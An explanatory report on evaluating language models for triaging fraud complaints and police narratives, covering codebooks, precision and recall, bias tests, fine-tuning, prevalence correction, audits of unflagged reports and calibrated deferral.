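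The deliberately simple prompt told the model to act as a professional fraud detection analyst, named the topic and asked for a yes or no. Five models each answered twice with the codebook and twice without it. The tests ran between November 2025 and May 2026, and OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since. The table shows how the codebook changed precision and recall in the first run listed for each model.

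| Topic | Model | Precision without codebook | Precision with codebook | Recall without codebook | Recall with codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor scam | GPT 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Impostor scam | GPT 5.2 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Impostor scam | GPT 5.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Impostor scam | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Impostor scam | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
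| Identity theft | GPT 4.1 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Identity theft | GPT 5.2 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Identity theft | GPT 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Identity theft | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Identity theft | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The codebook raised precision for every model on both topics, by a little over 0.2 on average. For GPT 5.2 on impostor scams, the scores imply that false alarms fell from about 170 to about 12.

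With the codebook, the models also missed more impostor scams on average, a drawback the researchers do not discuss. GPT 5.2 missed about 9 without the codebook and about 34 with it, and average recall on that topic fell from 0.93 to 0.88. Most of the models applied the label less readily under the codebook's stricter definition. That suits an office that wants a list with few complaints wrongly included, but perhaps not one trying to reach every victim who is still sending money.

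Two runs of the same model could also differ. With the same codebook and complaints, GPT 5.5 missed about 17 of the 187 impostor scams in one run and about 32 in the other. Its precision hardly changed, and staff who saw only the flagged complaints would have had no sign that it was missing more scams.

### Why identity theft needed a definition

Without a codebook, GPT 5.5 had a precision of 0.50 on identity theft, compared with 0.44 for flagging every complaint in the set. The model flagged about two-thirds of the complaints that did not describe identity theft under the researchers' definition.

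The codebook follows a federal law that defines identity theft narrowly. Opening a new card in the victim's name counts because it requires the victim's identity details. Misusing an existing card often does not require them, so the codebook classifies it as credit card fraud. Most people would call that identity theft too, and public guidance from the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation is loose enough to allow it. Chai and colleagues suggest that the models had learned this looser meaning from their training text, which would explain why they scored much better from the start on impostor scams, a term that agencies use consistently.

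On this reading, the models' errors came from applying a different definition rather than from misinterpreting the complaints. The codebook cut GPT 5.5's false alarms from about 367 to about 77 and raised its recall. A more capable model alone would not have solved the problem. GPT 5.5 was among the newest models tested, but without the codebook it had the lowest precision on identity theft, below the older GPT 4.1.

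The codebook also contains choices that another agency might reject. If a consumer claims identity theft and nothing in the complaint contradicts it, the label applies, even with no supporting detail. That suits researchers who want to find every relevant complaint, but a police unit looking for cases with evidence would need a different rule, and a high score against this codebook would not show how well a model follows the unit's own. (Anyone who has read a published codebook can also write a complaint to fit it.)

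### Vulnerability in Boston police narratives

In *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2025) tested whether a model could find signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness in police notes as well as human readers could. Boston officers wrote the notes about people they had stopped or observed. The notes are public, short (a median of 81 words) and full of shorthand.

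Each narrative received one of three labels for each vulnerability. "Positive" meant clear evidence, "negative" meant none, and "inconclusive" covered possible signs that had another plausible explanation, such as a person asleep in a car. The third label matters because officers do not write these notes to document vulnerability, and forcing a yes or no would hide how often the text is ambiguous.

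The team tested Meta's Llama 3, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have since overtaken them. One type of prompt quoted the codebook word for word. The team also wrote a shorter prompt for the two Llama models only, and revised it repeatedly to correct mistakes. Each model labelled every narrative ten times for each vulnerability, and the team took the majority label as its answer. For comparison, two people with no special training labelled 500 narratives, and the team settled the labellers' disagreements. The team chose the 500 to include more positive and inconclusive cases than a random sample would.

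The models were best at recognising narratives with nothing relevant in them. When all ten of GPT-4o's answers were negative, people agreed in 98.9% to 100% of cases, depending on the vulnerability. These cases made up 49% to 63% of the narratives. The smallest model, with the rewritten prompt, reached 95% to 99% agreement on a similar share. A team could therefore have left about half of the narratives unread and missed very little.

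Positive labels were less dependable. When all ten of GPT-4o's answers were positive, they matched the human label 91% of the time for homelessness and 90% for substance misuse, but this happened in only 11% and 6% of the 500 narratives. Inconclusive labels rarely matched more than 70% to 80% of the time, even when all ten answers agreed. GPT-4o also overused that label, calling 48 narratives inconclusive for substance misuse where people had seen no evidence of it.

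To measure how much a model's ten answers varied, the researchers used entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the ten answers that gave label i. Ten identical answers give H = 0, a split of seven to three gives about 0.88, and an even split between two labels gives 1. Entropy was consistently lower where the model agreed with people than where it disagreed. Repeated runs therefore give a rough measure of confidence, which a centre could use for deferral (passing the least certain cases to a person). The measure is only rough because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. The smallest model sometimes treated nervous or erratic behaviour as a sign of drug use without being instructed to.

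### Changing race and sex in the text

A model might label the same events differently depending on who the person is. To test this, Relins and colleagues took 100 narratives that each had one clearly described subject and had GPT-4o rewrite them with every combination of three descriptions of sex (female, male, unknown) and five of race (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White, unknown). This produced 1,500 texts in which only those descriptions changed. The models then labelled all of them, and the researchers fitted the equation

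log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ Race + β₂ Sex + u

where p is the chance of a positive or inconclusive label, and u is a separate adjustment for each original narrative. Because u absorbs how suggestive the events are, β₁ and β₂ pick up only the effect of the changed words.

Most effects were too small to distinguish from chance. The largest was 5.4 percentage points, for people described as Asian when the smallest model labelled alcohol dependence. For homelessness, the 70-billion-parameter model flagged people of every stated race 2 to 3.4 points less often than people whose race was not stated, which suggests that whether race was stated mattered more than which race it was. GPT-4o was 2.8 points less likely to flag alcohol dependence in a person described as Black. The researchers consider these effects minor compared with the normal variation between runs, but warn that small differences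 can add up over many thousands of records.

The test covers one way bias could enter. If officers describe the behaviour of Black and White people in different words, those words stay in the text when the race is changed, so the test does not measure how the model responds to them. A similar test for fraud reports would probably need to vary other things, such as the victim's age, spelling and fluency in English, because victims write these reports themselves and seldom state their race.

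### A local model on UK incident logs

The team could send Boston's records to OpenAI because they are public. No UK police force would allow that with its logs, which contain names, addresses and phone numbers. In Relins and Birks (2026), *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, two of the same researchers adapted the method to 2,977 incident logs from one area of an unnamed UK force. They ran everything inside a secure university system with a single modest graphics card.

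The police force first removed every word not on an approved list, about 7% of all words. The researchers then split logs of more than 400 words, which produced 3,850 segments in total. They chose the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 because a much larger model would not fit on the graphics card. It did not follow the instructions reliably, so they fine-tuned it.

The researchers had no labelled UK logs to train on, so they had GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model from 2024, label a selection of the Boston narratives, and used 10,000 of its complete answers as training examples. Training a small model to imitate a larger one is called knowledge distillation. They trained with QLoRA, as BEACON's developers did. No UK text left the secure system.

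The fine-tuned model first quoted up to two passages that might indicate the vulnerability, or reported that there were none. If it quoted any, it then graded the evidence as strong, moderate or weak. It did this five times for each combination of segment and vulnerability, 77,000 times in all, with a setting that let its answers vary.

The model's "none" answers were very stable, but its grades of evidence strength varied between runs, and some segments received "none" in one run and "strong" in another. The model could not distinguish "weak" from "moderate", so the researchers reduced the scale to three labels based on the five votes. A segment counted as strong evidence if it had at least three "strong" votes and fewer than two "none" votes, and as no evidence if it had at least three "none" votes and fewer than two "strong" votes. They labelled all other segments "uncertain".

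One reviewer then checked 250 segments for all four vulnerabilities. The table shows how often the reviewer accepted the model's label.

| Indicator | No evidence | Uncertain | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 126 of 131 | 9 of 62 | 57 of 57 |
| Substance misuse | 165 of 166 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 34 |
| Alcohol dependence | 169 of 170 | 27 of 54 | 25 of 26 |
| Homelessness | 171 of 171 | 5 of 50 | 29 of 29 |

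The model was again good at ruling out indicators. It was also right about strong evidence for three of the four indicators, but fewer than half of its strong labels for substance misuse were correct. It had often confused alcohol with drugs or taken one instance of drug use as a lasting problem. The uncertain labels mostly erred towards reporting an indicator that was absent, such as treating hotel stays as homelessness and hospital visits as mental ill health.

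### Raw and adjusted prevalence

The researchers wanted to estimate prevalence, the share of incidents that involve each vulnerability. Counting the model's labels would have given the wrong answer, so they used the review to correct the count. For each of the model's labels, they worked out how often the reviewer had kept it, raised it or lowered it, and then relabelled all 3,850 segments at random in those proportions. They repeated this 10,000 times, each time with a new random resample of the 250 reviewed segments, to get a middle estimate and a range. *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025) takes a related approach to hate crime in Swedish police reports, combining a model's labels for the whole collection with expert labels for part of it.

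| Indicator (any evidence) | Raw model output | Adjusted estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The raw output overstated all four, and its figure for homelessness was more than three times too high. For strong evidence alone, however, the adjustment raised the share of incidents involving mental ill health from 12.1% to 17.1%, because the reviewer had found strong evidence in many cases that the model had rated as uncertain.

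The adjusted figures also have weaknesses. The reviewer saw the model's label before judging it, which may have made agreement more likely, and no second person repeated the work. The correction for mental ill health also depends heavily on five segments in which the reviewer found mental ill health and the model had not. Applying the rate of such cases to the 2,101 incidents that the model had cleared contributes at least 80 of the estimated 682. That rate may be too high for ordinary incidents, because most of the reviewed segments were included after the model had flagged them for some vulnerability, and people with one vulnerability often have another.

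Relins and Birks conclude that the method can support estimates for a whole area but that the margin of error "argues strongly against" using the labels to triage individual cases. *Using AI to estimate how often UK police encounter vulnerable people* (2026), published by their institute, the Vulnerability & Policing Futures Research Centre, also says the method can support area-wide estimates, but warns against treating uncorrected output as a measurement.

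The warning about individual cases is convincing for the uncertain labels and for substance misuse, but less obviously right for strong evidence of mental ill health, given how police flag incidents now. Control room staff had flagged 358 incidents for mental ill health, and the model found strong evidence in another 220 unflagged ones. The unflagged incidents of this kind that the researchers checked contained explicit references to suicidal thoughts, self-harm and named conditions. Using the model to prompt a second look at those 220 logs might well help, though nobody should rely on it to clear or close a case.

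### What carries over to fraud

Police officers wrote these records, and none were fraud reports, so the error rates do not transfer to reports written by fraud victims. Of the four sorting jobs, flagging danger to the victim is the closest match, and the bookkeeper's report shows where it would be difficult. The model in the UK study could grade evidence of mental ill health as strong only if the text discussed it directly. It would probably have graded her remark about no longer seeing much point in anything as moderate or weak, the grades where its answers most often contradicted each other.

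With fraud reports, a model seems likely to clear many narratives that contain nothing relevant but over-flag the ambiguous ones, because this pattern appeared in both countries and with every model size. Relins and Birks suspect that the task itself, rather than any one model, causes the over-flagging. They may be right, but the UK result is weaker support than it looks, because the UK model learned from GPT-4o-mini and could have picked up the tendency from it.

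In these studies, a "clear negative" meant that nobody needed to read the narrative for signs of vulnerability. A centre may still need to read such a fraud report for other evidence, such as an account number that links 300 victims.

### Fraud reports from police files

Published tests on fraud reports from police files are rarer. Two Chinese studies used such reports, but their classifiers are now dated. *KLCBL* (2024) draws on telecom and online fraud reports that police stations in one city entered in 2023, and *A Text Classification Model Combining Adversarial Training with Pre-trained Language Model* (2024) sorts fraud reports from a city police bureau into 14 types. These include separate types for "pig slaughtering", in which the offender builds a relationship before proposing an investment, for other dating frauds, and for fake investment platforms. The bookkeeper's report would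 go under "pig slaughtering", so it would not cause the conflict between categories that it would in the FBI's codebook. The *KLCBL* reports were tidier than most victims' descriptions, because officers had followed a standard procedure to record the contact method, the accounts and the payments.

The most substantial recent test, from Korea, is reported in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026), which describes a set of models meant to help citizens, banks and police at each stage of a scam. Much of the data is real, including 14,030 recorded conversations between scammers and victims from the Korean National Police Agency, 24,947 scam text messages that victims had reported, and 2,361 transcripts of emergency calls. But the part closest to triage, which assigns one of 111 offence types to a description of a crime, used cases from legal research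 collections with synthetic ones added. Its best accuracy, 0.98, therefore does not show how well the model would label a victim's own report.

The results on real messages are more useful. The researchers compared small models they had fine-tuned with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 that had no task-specific training. When sorting text messages into seven types, GPT-4o missed 327 of 501 overseas payment frauds, while a fine-tuned model called SOLAR missed ten. Both commercial models missed all 50 "voice spam" messages, and SOLAR missed none. Because these errors are so concentrated, they look more like a mismatch over what the categories mean than a failure to understand Korean. The errors on identity theft in the US complaints look similar.

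Fine-tuning gave uneven results. On extracting account numbers, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights scored an F1 of 0.94, against 0.35 for GPT-4o, while SOLAR, also fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.03. Models had to mark the whole number exactly, so some of the low scores may reflect small errors at the start or end of a number. Even so, a police force that chose SOLAR for its excellent message labels would have had a system that almost never returned a usable account number.

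### How often people agree on a label

All these scores treat a person's judgement as correct, but people disagree more than the tables show. In Boston, the research team had to decide between the two human readers' labels in about 10% of narratives for mental ill health, alcohol dependence and homelessness, and in 23.6% for substance misuse. A model can hardly be expected to match the final label more reliably than the readers matched each other.

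Chai and colleagues report strong agreement between their three labellers, with Cohen's kappa at 0.80 or above, but they measured it on only ten complaints per topic. A single disagreement in ten is enough to lower kappa to about 0.80. After that check, only one person labelled each complaint. The researchers changed 38 of the impostor labels during the experiments and do not explain how they chose which labels to re-examine. GPT 5.5's better run with the codebook made about 28 errors, so the differences between the best models are smaller than the number of labels the researchers changed.

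In Wen and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025, agreed least with the annotators on the same two manipulation labels where the annotators agreed least with each other. When trained people disagree about a passage, a clearer definition is likely to help more than a better model.

### Fine-tuning against prompting

The largest direct comparison on police text, *Prose and Cons* by Abrams and Choi, covers police stops rather than fraud. It used 41,332 reports in which officers explained why they had stopped someone, each with a lawyer's judgement on whether the stop was legal. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model agreed with the lawyers in 87.9% of test cases. OpenAI's o3, a newer and more capable model from April 2025, reached 81.5% with a detailed prompt and without fine-tuning. Since 80.3% of the stops were legal, calling every stop legal would have done almost as well as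 o3. A simple statistical model based on word counts did better than o3, at 83.4%, which fits what Ma and colleagues found with scam reports.

Some of the fine-tuned model's advantage must come from learning how one group of lawyers judged the stops. Those lawyers represented people suing the city, and the city's own attorney agreed with them on 87.0% of the 1,311 stops that both sides judged. A police force that wants its own standard applied consistently would train a model to learn that standard, but this becomes a fault if the standard is wrong.

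The gap between the models was wider in how well their confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Using only its most confident answers, the fine-tuned model could label 74.6% of stops with 95% accuracy and leave the rest to a person, compared with 17.0% for the prompted o3. CREST, a UK security research centre, describes a much smaller fine-tuned model that extracts a missing detail from short police narratives. It could handle about 60% of records automatically, with roughly one error in 20.

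These results favour fine-tuning, but the prompted models in the Korean test are now old, and none of the studies tested a fine-tuned model and a 2026 model with a full codebook on the same fraud reports. With a codebook and no training, Chai and colleagues' five models averaged 0.88 for both precision and recall on impostor scams. An agency without thousands of reliable labels would probably do better to start with a prompted model and a codebook, and to label a few hundred of its own reports to check the results.

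Small models need little computing power, but labeling their training data can take a lot of work. CREST's model took less than two hours to train on an ordinary processor and under three minutes to process 15,000 records. Abrams and Choi trained their model on more than 22,000 reports that lawyers had read. Distillation avoids this work by training a small model on a larger model's outputs, but the small model then copies the larger model's mistakes. Prompting needs no training labels, but commercial providers charge for every report each time it is run. Relins and colleagues limited GPT-4o to 500 narratives because of the price.

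**Data security.** If a fine-tuned model is small enough to run on a police computer, police can process victims' accounts without sending them elsewhere. They can also do this with a prompted model if its weights are public and their hardware is good enough, but the strongest commercial models run only on their owners' or partners' servers. In every test described here that sent complaints or police narratives to a commercial model, the text was already public or the researchers had permission. Relins and Birks avoided the problem by training a model on public American records and running it on private British ones.

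**Upkeep.** When a new fraud type appears, an agency that relies on prompting can add a paragraph to the codebook the same day, while a fine-tuned model may need new labelled examples and another round of training. However, a company can change or withdraw a commercial model without notice, while an agency that keeps its own weights can keep using the exact model it tested. Prompts also need more maintenance than they appear to. Relins and Birks had to add instructions to correct errors that their particular model made on their logs, and they expect that anyone using the prompts at another force would have to test and rewrite them.

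## Error rates, rare urgent cases and audits of unflagged reports

A model that does well on a few hundred test reports can still send staff mostly false alarms when urgent cases are rare. In an invented example, a centre receives 10,000 reports in a month, of which 200 are urgent, meaning that someone needs to act within days. The model has a recall of 90%, so it finds 180 of the urgent reports and misses 20. Its false-positive rate, the share of non-urgent reports that it wrongly flags, is 5%, so it also flags 490 of the 9,800 non-urgent reports. Staff therefore get 670 flagged reports, of which only 180, or 27%, are urgent.

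On a test set with equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent reports, the same model would have a precision of 95%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, but the centre could learn almost nothing from it about its own workload.

### Moving the threshold

Before a language model answers yes or no, it gives each possible word a probability, and a centre can use the probability of "yes" as a score. The centre then flags every report that scores above a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, it finds more of the urgent reports but also gets more false alarms. The table extends the example with a stricter threshold, a looser one, a month with half as many urgent reports, and a program that never flags anything.

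| Setting | Urgent found | Urgent missed | False alarms | Precision | Correct labels (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 140 | 60 | 98 | 59% | 9,842 |
| Original threshold | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% | 9,490 |
| Loose threshold | 194 | 6 | 1,470 | 12% | 8,524 |
| Original threshold, 100 urgent reports | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% | 9,495 |
| Never flags | 0 | 200 | 0 | – | 9,800 |

The strict threshold has the highest overall accuracy even though it misses 60 urgent reports, and the program that never flags anything comes second. Because 98% of reports are not urgent, accuracy mostly measures how rarely the model flags non-urgent reports.

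It is more useful to compare thresholds by how many false alarms come with each extra urgent report found. Moving from the strict threshold to the original one finds 40 more urgent reports, with about ten false alarms for each. Moving from the original threshold to the loose one finds another 14, with 70 false alarms for each. Whether the extra reports justify the false alarms depends on how much harm results from missing an urgent report and how many reports staff can read.

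When the base rate halves, precision falls from 27% to 15% although the model has not changed. Staff might well conclude that the model had got worse. Precision falls further as the label gets rarer. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest uses language models to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. They calculate that if one view in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all positive labels wrong.

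### Correcting the total

A manager who counted flags would report that 6.7% of the month's reports were urgent, when the true share is 2%. The count can be corrected if the model's error rates are known. Let π be the true share and p the flagged share. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of non-urgent reports that the model correctly leaves unflagged (here 95%). Flags come from urgent reports that the model finds and from non-urgent reports that it wrongly flags, so

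p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for labels from language models.

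The result depends heavily on the specificity. If the centre estimated specificity at 96%, the corrected share would be 3.1%, and at 94% it would be 0.8%. Below 93.3% the formula gives a negative number, in which case *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero. That study measured specificity on 94 examples, so one more error would change the figure by about one percentage point. To estimate a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point, a centre would need to check about 1,800 non-urgent reports.

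*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator is small. This happens when the model is little better than guessing. If a model flags nothing, no formula can recover the true share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that a flag rate near zero from a model with low recall does not indicate how common the problem is. A week with few flags may mean that fewer victims are in danger, or that offenders have adopted a method the model does not recognise.

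The formula assumes that error rates stay the same, but a new kind of scam or a new model version can change them. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate the rates from a random subsample of the same daily stream, because hand-picked test sets can give the wrong rates. They apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. In the example, it is three-quarters of that share. They also treat a sudden rise in the measured share as suspect until they have rerun the labeling and had experts review the most influential positives.

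Even with a perfectly corrected total, the manager would know only that about 200 reports were urgent, not which 490 of the 670 flags are false or which 20 urgent reports the model missed. Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement and takes no action against any user because of them. Similarly, Relins and Birks accepted corrected area totals for UK incident logs but advised against triaging individual cases.

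### Twenty misses among 9,330 reports

The 20 missed reports, all from people who need urgent help, are among 9,330 that the model did not flag, or about one in 467. If a supervisor checks 300 of the 9,330 at random, there is a 52% chance of finding none of the 20.

A sample with no urgent reports puts an upper limit on the share of unflagged reports that are urgent. If that share is m, the chance that n random unflagged reports contain no urgent ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives roughly 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were claiming complication rates of zero. If a sample of 300 contains no urgent reports, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1%, or 93 missed reports in this pile.

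The table shows what larger checks would establish if they also found no misses. The recall column assumes that staff have read every flagged report and confirmed the 180 urgent ones. The last column gives the chance that a check finds no misses when 20 exist.

| Unflagged reports checked, none urgent | Upper limit on share missed | Misses still possible | Lowest recall still possible | Chance of a clean check with 20 misses |
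|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 93 | 66% | 52% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 47 | 79% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 28 | 87% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 95% | under 0.1% |

Even with a limit of 1%, the model may miss a third of urgent reports. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) warn against mistaking a low rate of misses among all items for high recall. In their example, 1% of all items are relevant and an audit shows that misses make up at most 0.5% of all items, which guarantees a recall of only 50%.

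For any limit m below 100%, the exact sample size for an audit that finds no misses is n = log(0.05) / log(1 − m), rounded up. That gives 299 reports for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of reports that an auditor must read, even if the auditor chooses each report based on the earlier ones. In this example, when there are no misses, the auditor must read at least 840 unflagged reports on average to reliably rule out ten or more. A simple random sample needs about 2,400.

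Few centres could read 3,000 extra reports every month, but many could read 300 a month and pool the results over ten months, if the model and the kinds of report stayed much the same. With 20 misses a month, the pooled sample would probably contain about six. That is enough for a rough estimate of recall, which is more useful than a series of small checks that find no misses.

These limits assume that the reviewer recognises every urgent report. If the reviewer notices only 70% of them, finding none in a sample of 300 reports supports a limit of about 1.4% instead of 1%. That level of error is realistic, since Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, cite recall estimates of 25% to 80% for people reviewing legal documents.

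Random checks can measure the miss rate, but they are an inefficient way to find misses. Staff can find more by starting with the unflagged reports that scored just below the threshold. *AI for Research*, a Stanford team's account of its work on New York police body-camera recordings, shows how much choosing by score can help. The team looked for stops that officers had not documented. Reviewing the 300 recordings with the highest model scores gave a hit rate of 36.3%, against 18.7% for random selection, and found half of the undocumented stops with a quarter of the effort. A centre needs both kinds of check and should keep the results separate, because a sample chosen by score would distort the estimate of the overall miss rate.

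Splitting rejected items by confidence can also show where the misses are. In *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), researchers audited the papers they had screened out of a literature review. None of the 90 high-confidence rejections they sampled was relevant, so they accepted the other high-confidence rejections unread, although the rule of three still allows a miss rate of up to 3.3%. They also sampled 60 medium-confidence rejections, of which nine looked doubtful but none proved relevant. They reviewed the remaining medium-confidence rejections anyway and found 12 relevant papers that they would have missed if they had relied on the sample.

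### What happens when staff check only flagged reports

The easiest way to monitor a model is to record what staff decide about the reports it flags. This measures precision but not how many urgent reports the model misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by comparing a case where no unflagged report is urgent with one where every unflagged report is. Staff who read only flagged reports would see the same thing in both cases, so their records can't rule out the second.

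People tend to mistake good precision for good recall. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched a collection of legal documents until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found only 20%. Their precision was 79%, so most of the documents they retrieved were relevant, and they could not tell from these results how many relevant documents they had missed.

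Retraining can make the problem worse. Suppose the centre retrains its model on the month's results and treats every unflagged report as not urgent. The 180 confirmed cases and 490 corrected false alarms are useful training examples, but the 20 misses are wrongly labelled not urgent, which trains the model not to flag similar reports. If many of those victims described their distress indirectly, as the bookkeeper did, the new model will be even less likely to flag such reports.

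Suppose the retrained model, run on the same 10,000 reports, flags 400, of which 170 are urgent. Precision rises from 27% to 43%, and recall is 94% of the 180 urgent cases that staff know about. But recall across all 200 urgent cases falls from 90% to 85%, because the model misses ten more than before. The centre can't see this drop because it doesn't know about the other 20 cases, and the figures it can see look healthy.

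Leaving unflagged reports out of the training data keeps the model from learning the wrong things from them, but the data still contains none of the cases the model missed. Having people label a random sample of unflagged reports helps with both problems. Once the centre has retrained or adjusted the model on those labels, it needs a fresh sample to measure the result, because the model has already been fitted to the old one.

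### Calibration and deferral

Having a person review the reports a model is unsure about works best when the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

The best evidence from police text comes from the latest version of Abrams and Choi's study of 41,332 police stops. It adds a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, which agreed with the lawyers' judgements in 90.1% of test cases. The researchers rescaled the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" so that they added up to 1, and measured confidence as the distance of the "Yes" probability from 0.5. Accuracy was 98.7% on the more confident half of cases. The table shows how many stops each method could label before accuracy fell below 95%.

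| Method | Accuracy on all stops | Share labelled at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | 90.1% | 85.0% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 | 87.9% | 74.6% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 83.4% | 50.7% |
| Law student | 77.0% | 41.9% |
| Prompted GPT-5.2 | 81.5% | 17.0% |

The 15% of stops that GPT-4.1 would pass to a person are hard cases, and the overall figures imply that the model was right on only about 62% of them. Lawyers also found such cases hard. Among stops judged by lawyers for both sides, the lawyers agreed on 95.6% of the eighth where the model was most confident and 65.4% of the eighth where it was least confident. Deferral therefore sends people the cases on which they are most likely to disagree, so a centre cannot assume that human review will settle them correctly.

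A target of 95% accuracy suits police stops, about a fifth of which were illegal, but would be dangerous for rare urgent reports. If a model handled 8,500 of the 10,000 reports at 95% accuracy, it could make 425 errors, more than twice the number of urgent reports. Distance from 0.5 is also the wrong measure of doubt here, because a report with a 3% chance of being urgent would count as a very confident "no" even though it is more likely than average to be urgent. A centre should defer every report whose calibrated probability of being urgent exceeds a low limit, perhaps 1% or 2%.

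Calibration has to be checked again when the mix of reports changes. In the example, a flagged report has a 27% chance of being urgent in an ordinary month and a 15% chance when the base rate halves. Scores fitted to the ordinary month would then be too high.

Abrams and Choi's data include only stops that officers made, so the study cannot show how often officers had good grounds for a stop but let the person go. This gap, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem, matters little for auditing stops that took place, but a fraud centre with a similar gap in its data has to address it when looking for missed victims.

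### Asking the model how sure it is

Commercial models do not always give access to word probabilities, but users can prompt the model for a confidence score instead. The prompted GPT-5.2 in the table received detailed legal instructions and returned a number from 0 (definitely no legal grounds for the stop) to 100 (definitely legal grounds). It could label only 17% of stops at 95% accuracy, a much smaller share than the word-count model could. On the more confident half of cases, its accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 98.7% for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1. Its accuracy also did not fall steadily as less confident cases were added, which the researchers take as a sign that it was overconfident when its scores were extreme.

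There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the instructions asked for the strength of the legal grounds, which is not quite the same as confidence in the answer. A model with high confidence in its verdict could properly give a middling score to a stop with weak but sufficient grounds. Second, it is unclear which model was tested. The earlier version by Abrams and Choi gave the same figures, 81.5% and 17.0%, for OpenAI's older o3, and two different models would be unlikely to match so exactly.

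Even so, the result is a good reason not to close a report just because the model's stated confidence is 95%. Stated scores may still help rank reports, and a centre can test this by comparing them with the labels on a few hundred of its own reports. Pinterest has its labelling model include a stated confidence with each label, but judges the model's quality by random human checks and expert-labelled test sets. A centre could also run the same prompt several times and count how often the answers agree, as Relins and colleagues did with Boston police notes in 2025, though this costs more.

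### Closing a report and ordering a queue

The harm from the 20 missed reports depends on what happens to unflagged reports. Suppose staff can read 1,000 reports a day and eventually read all 10,000. If they read in random order, an urgent report waits five days on average. If they read the flagged reports first, they reach the 180 flagged urgent ones within a day, while the 20 missed ones wait about a third of a day longer than without the model. The benefit far outweighs the added delay, but a five-day wait could be too long for the bookkeeper, whose payment is due on Friday.

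If the centre automatically closes every unflagged report, the same 20 victims get no help at all. Many centres fall somewhere in between, because they never reach the end of the queue. If staff can read only 3,000 of the 10,000 reports, and choose at random once they have finished the flagged ones, about 15 of the 20 missed reports go unread. Nobody has decided to close them, but the effect is the same. (Without the model, a random 3,000 would leave about 140 urgent reports unread, so the model still helps a great deal.)

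The threshold should reflect this difference. If a miss is k times as harmful as an unnecessary reading, staff should read any report whose calibrated probability of being urgent is above 1/(1 + k). At k = 50, this threshold is about 2%. A miss does more harm when the report is closed than when it is placed later in a queue, so the threshold for closing reports should be lower. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which covers language models that screen studies for medical and other reviews, says the people affected by the decision should set the ratio for their own setting, and notes that a model that flags nearly everything to avoid misses saves little work. For a reporting centre, the ratio is a policy choice, so senior officers should make it openly, ideally with groups that represent victims, rather than leave it to whoever configures the software.

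Closing unflagged reports unread also removes the evidence needed to check the model. When staff work through the whole queue, they eventually label the unflagged reports as part of their normal work, and the centre can count the cases the model missed with little extra effort. A centre that closes these reports unread has to check a random sample of them to estimate how many the model missed.

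## Whether the model's written reasons can be trusted

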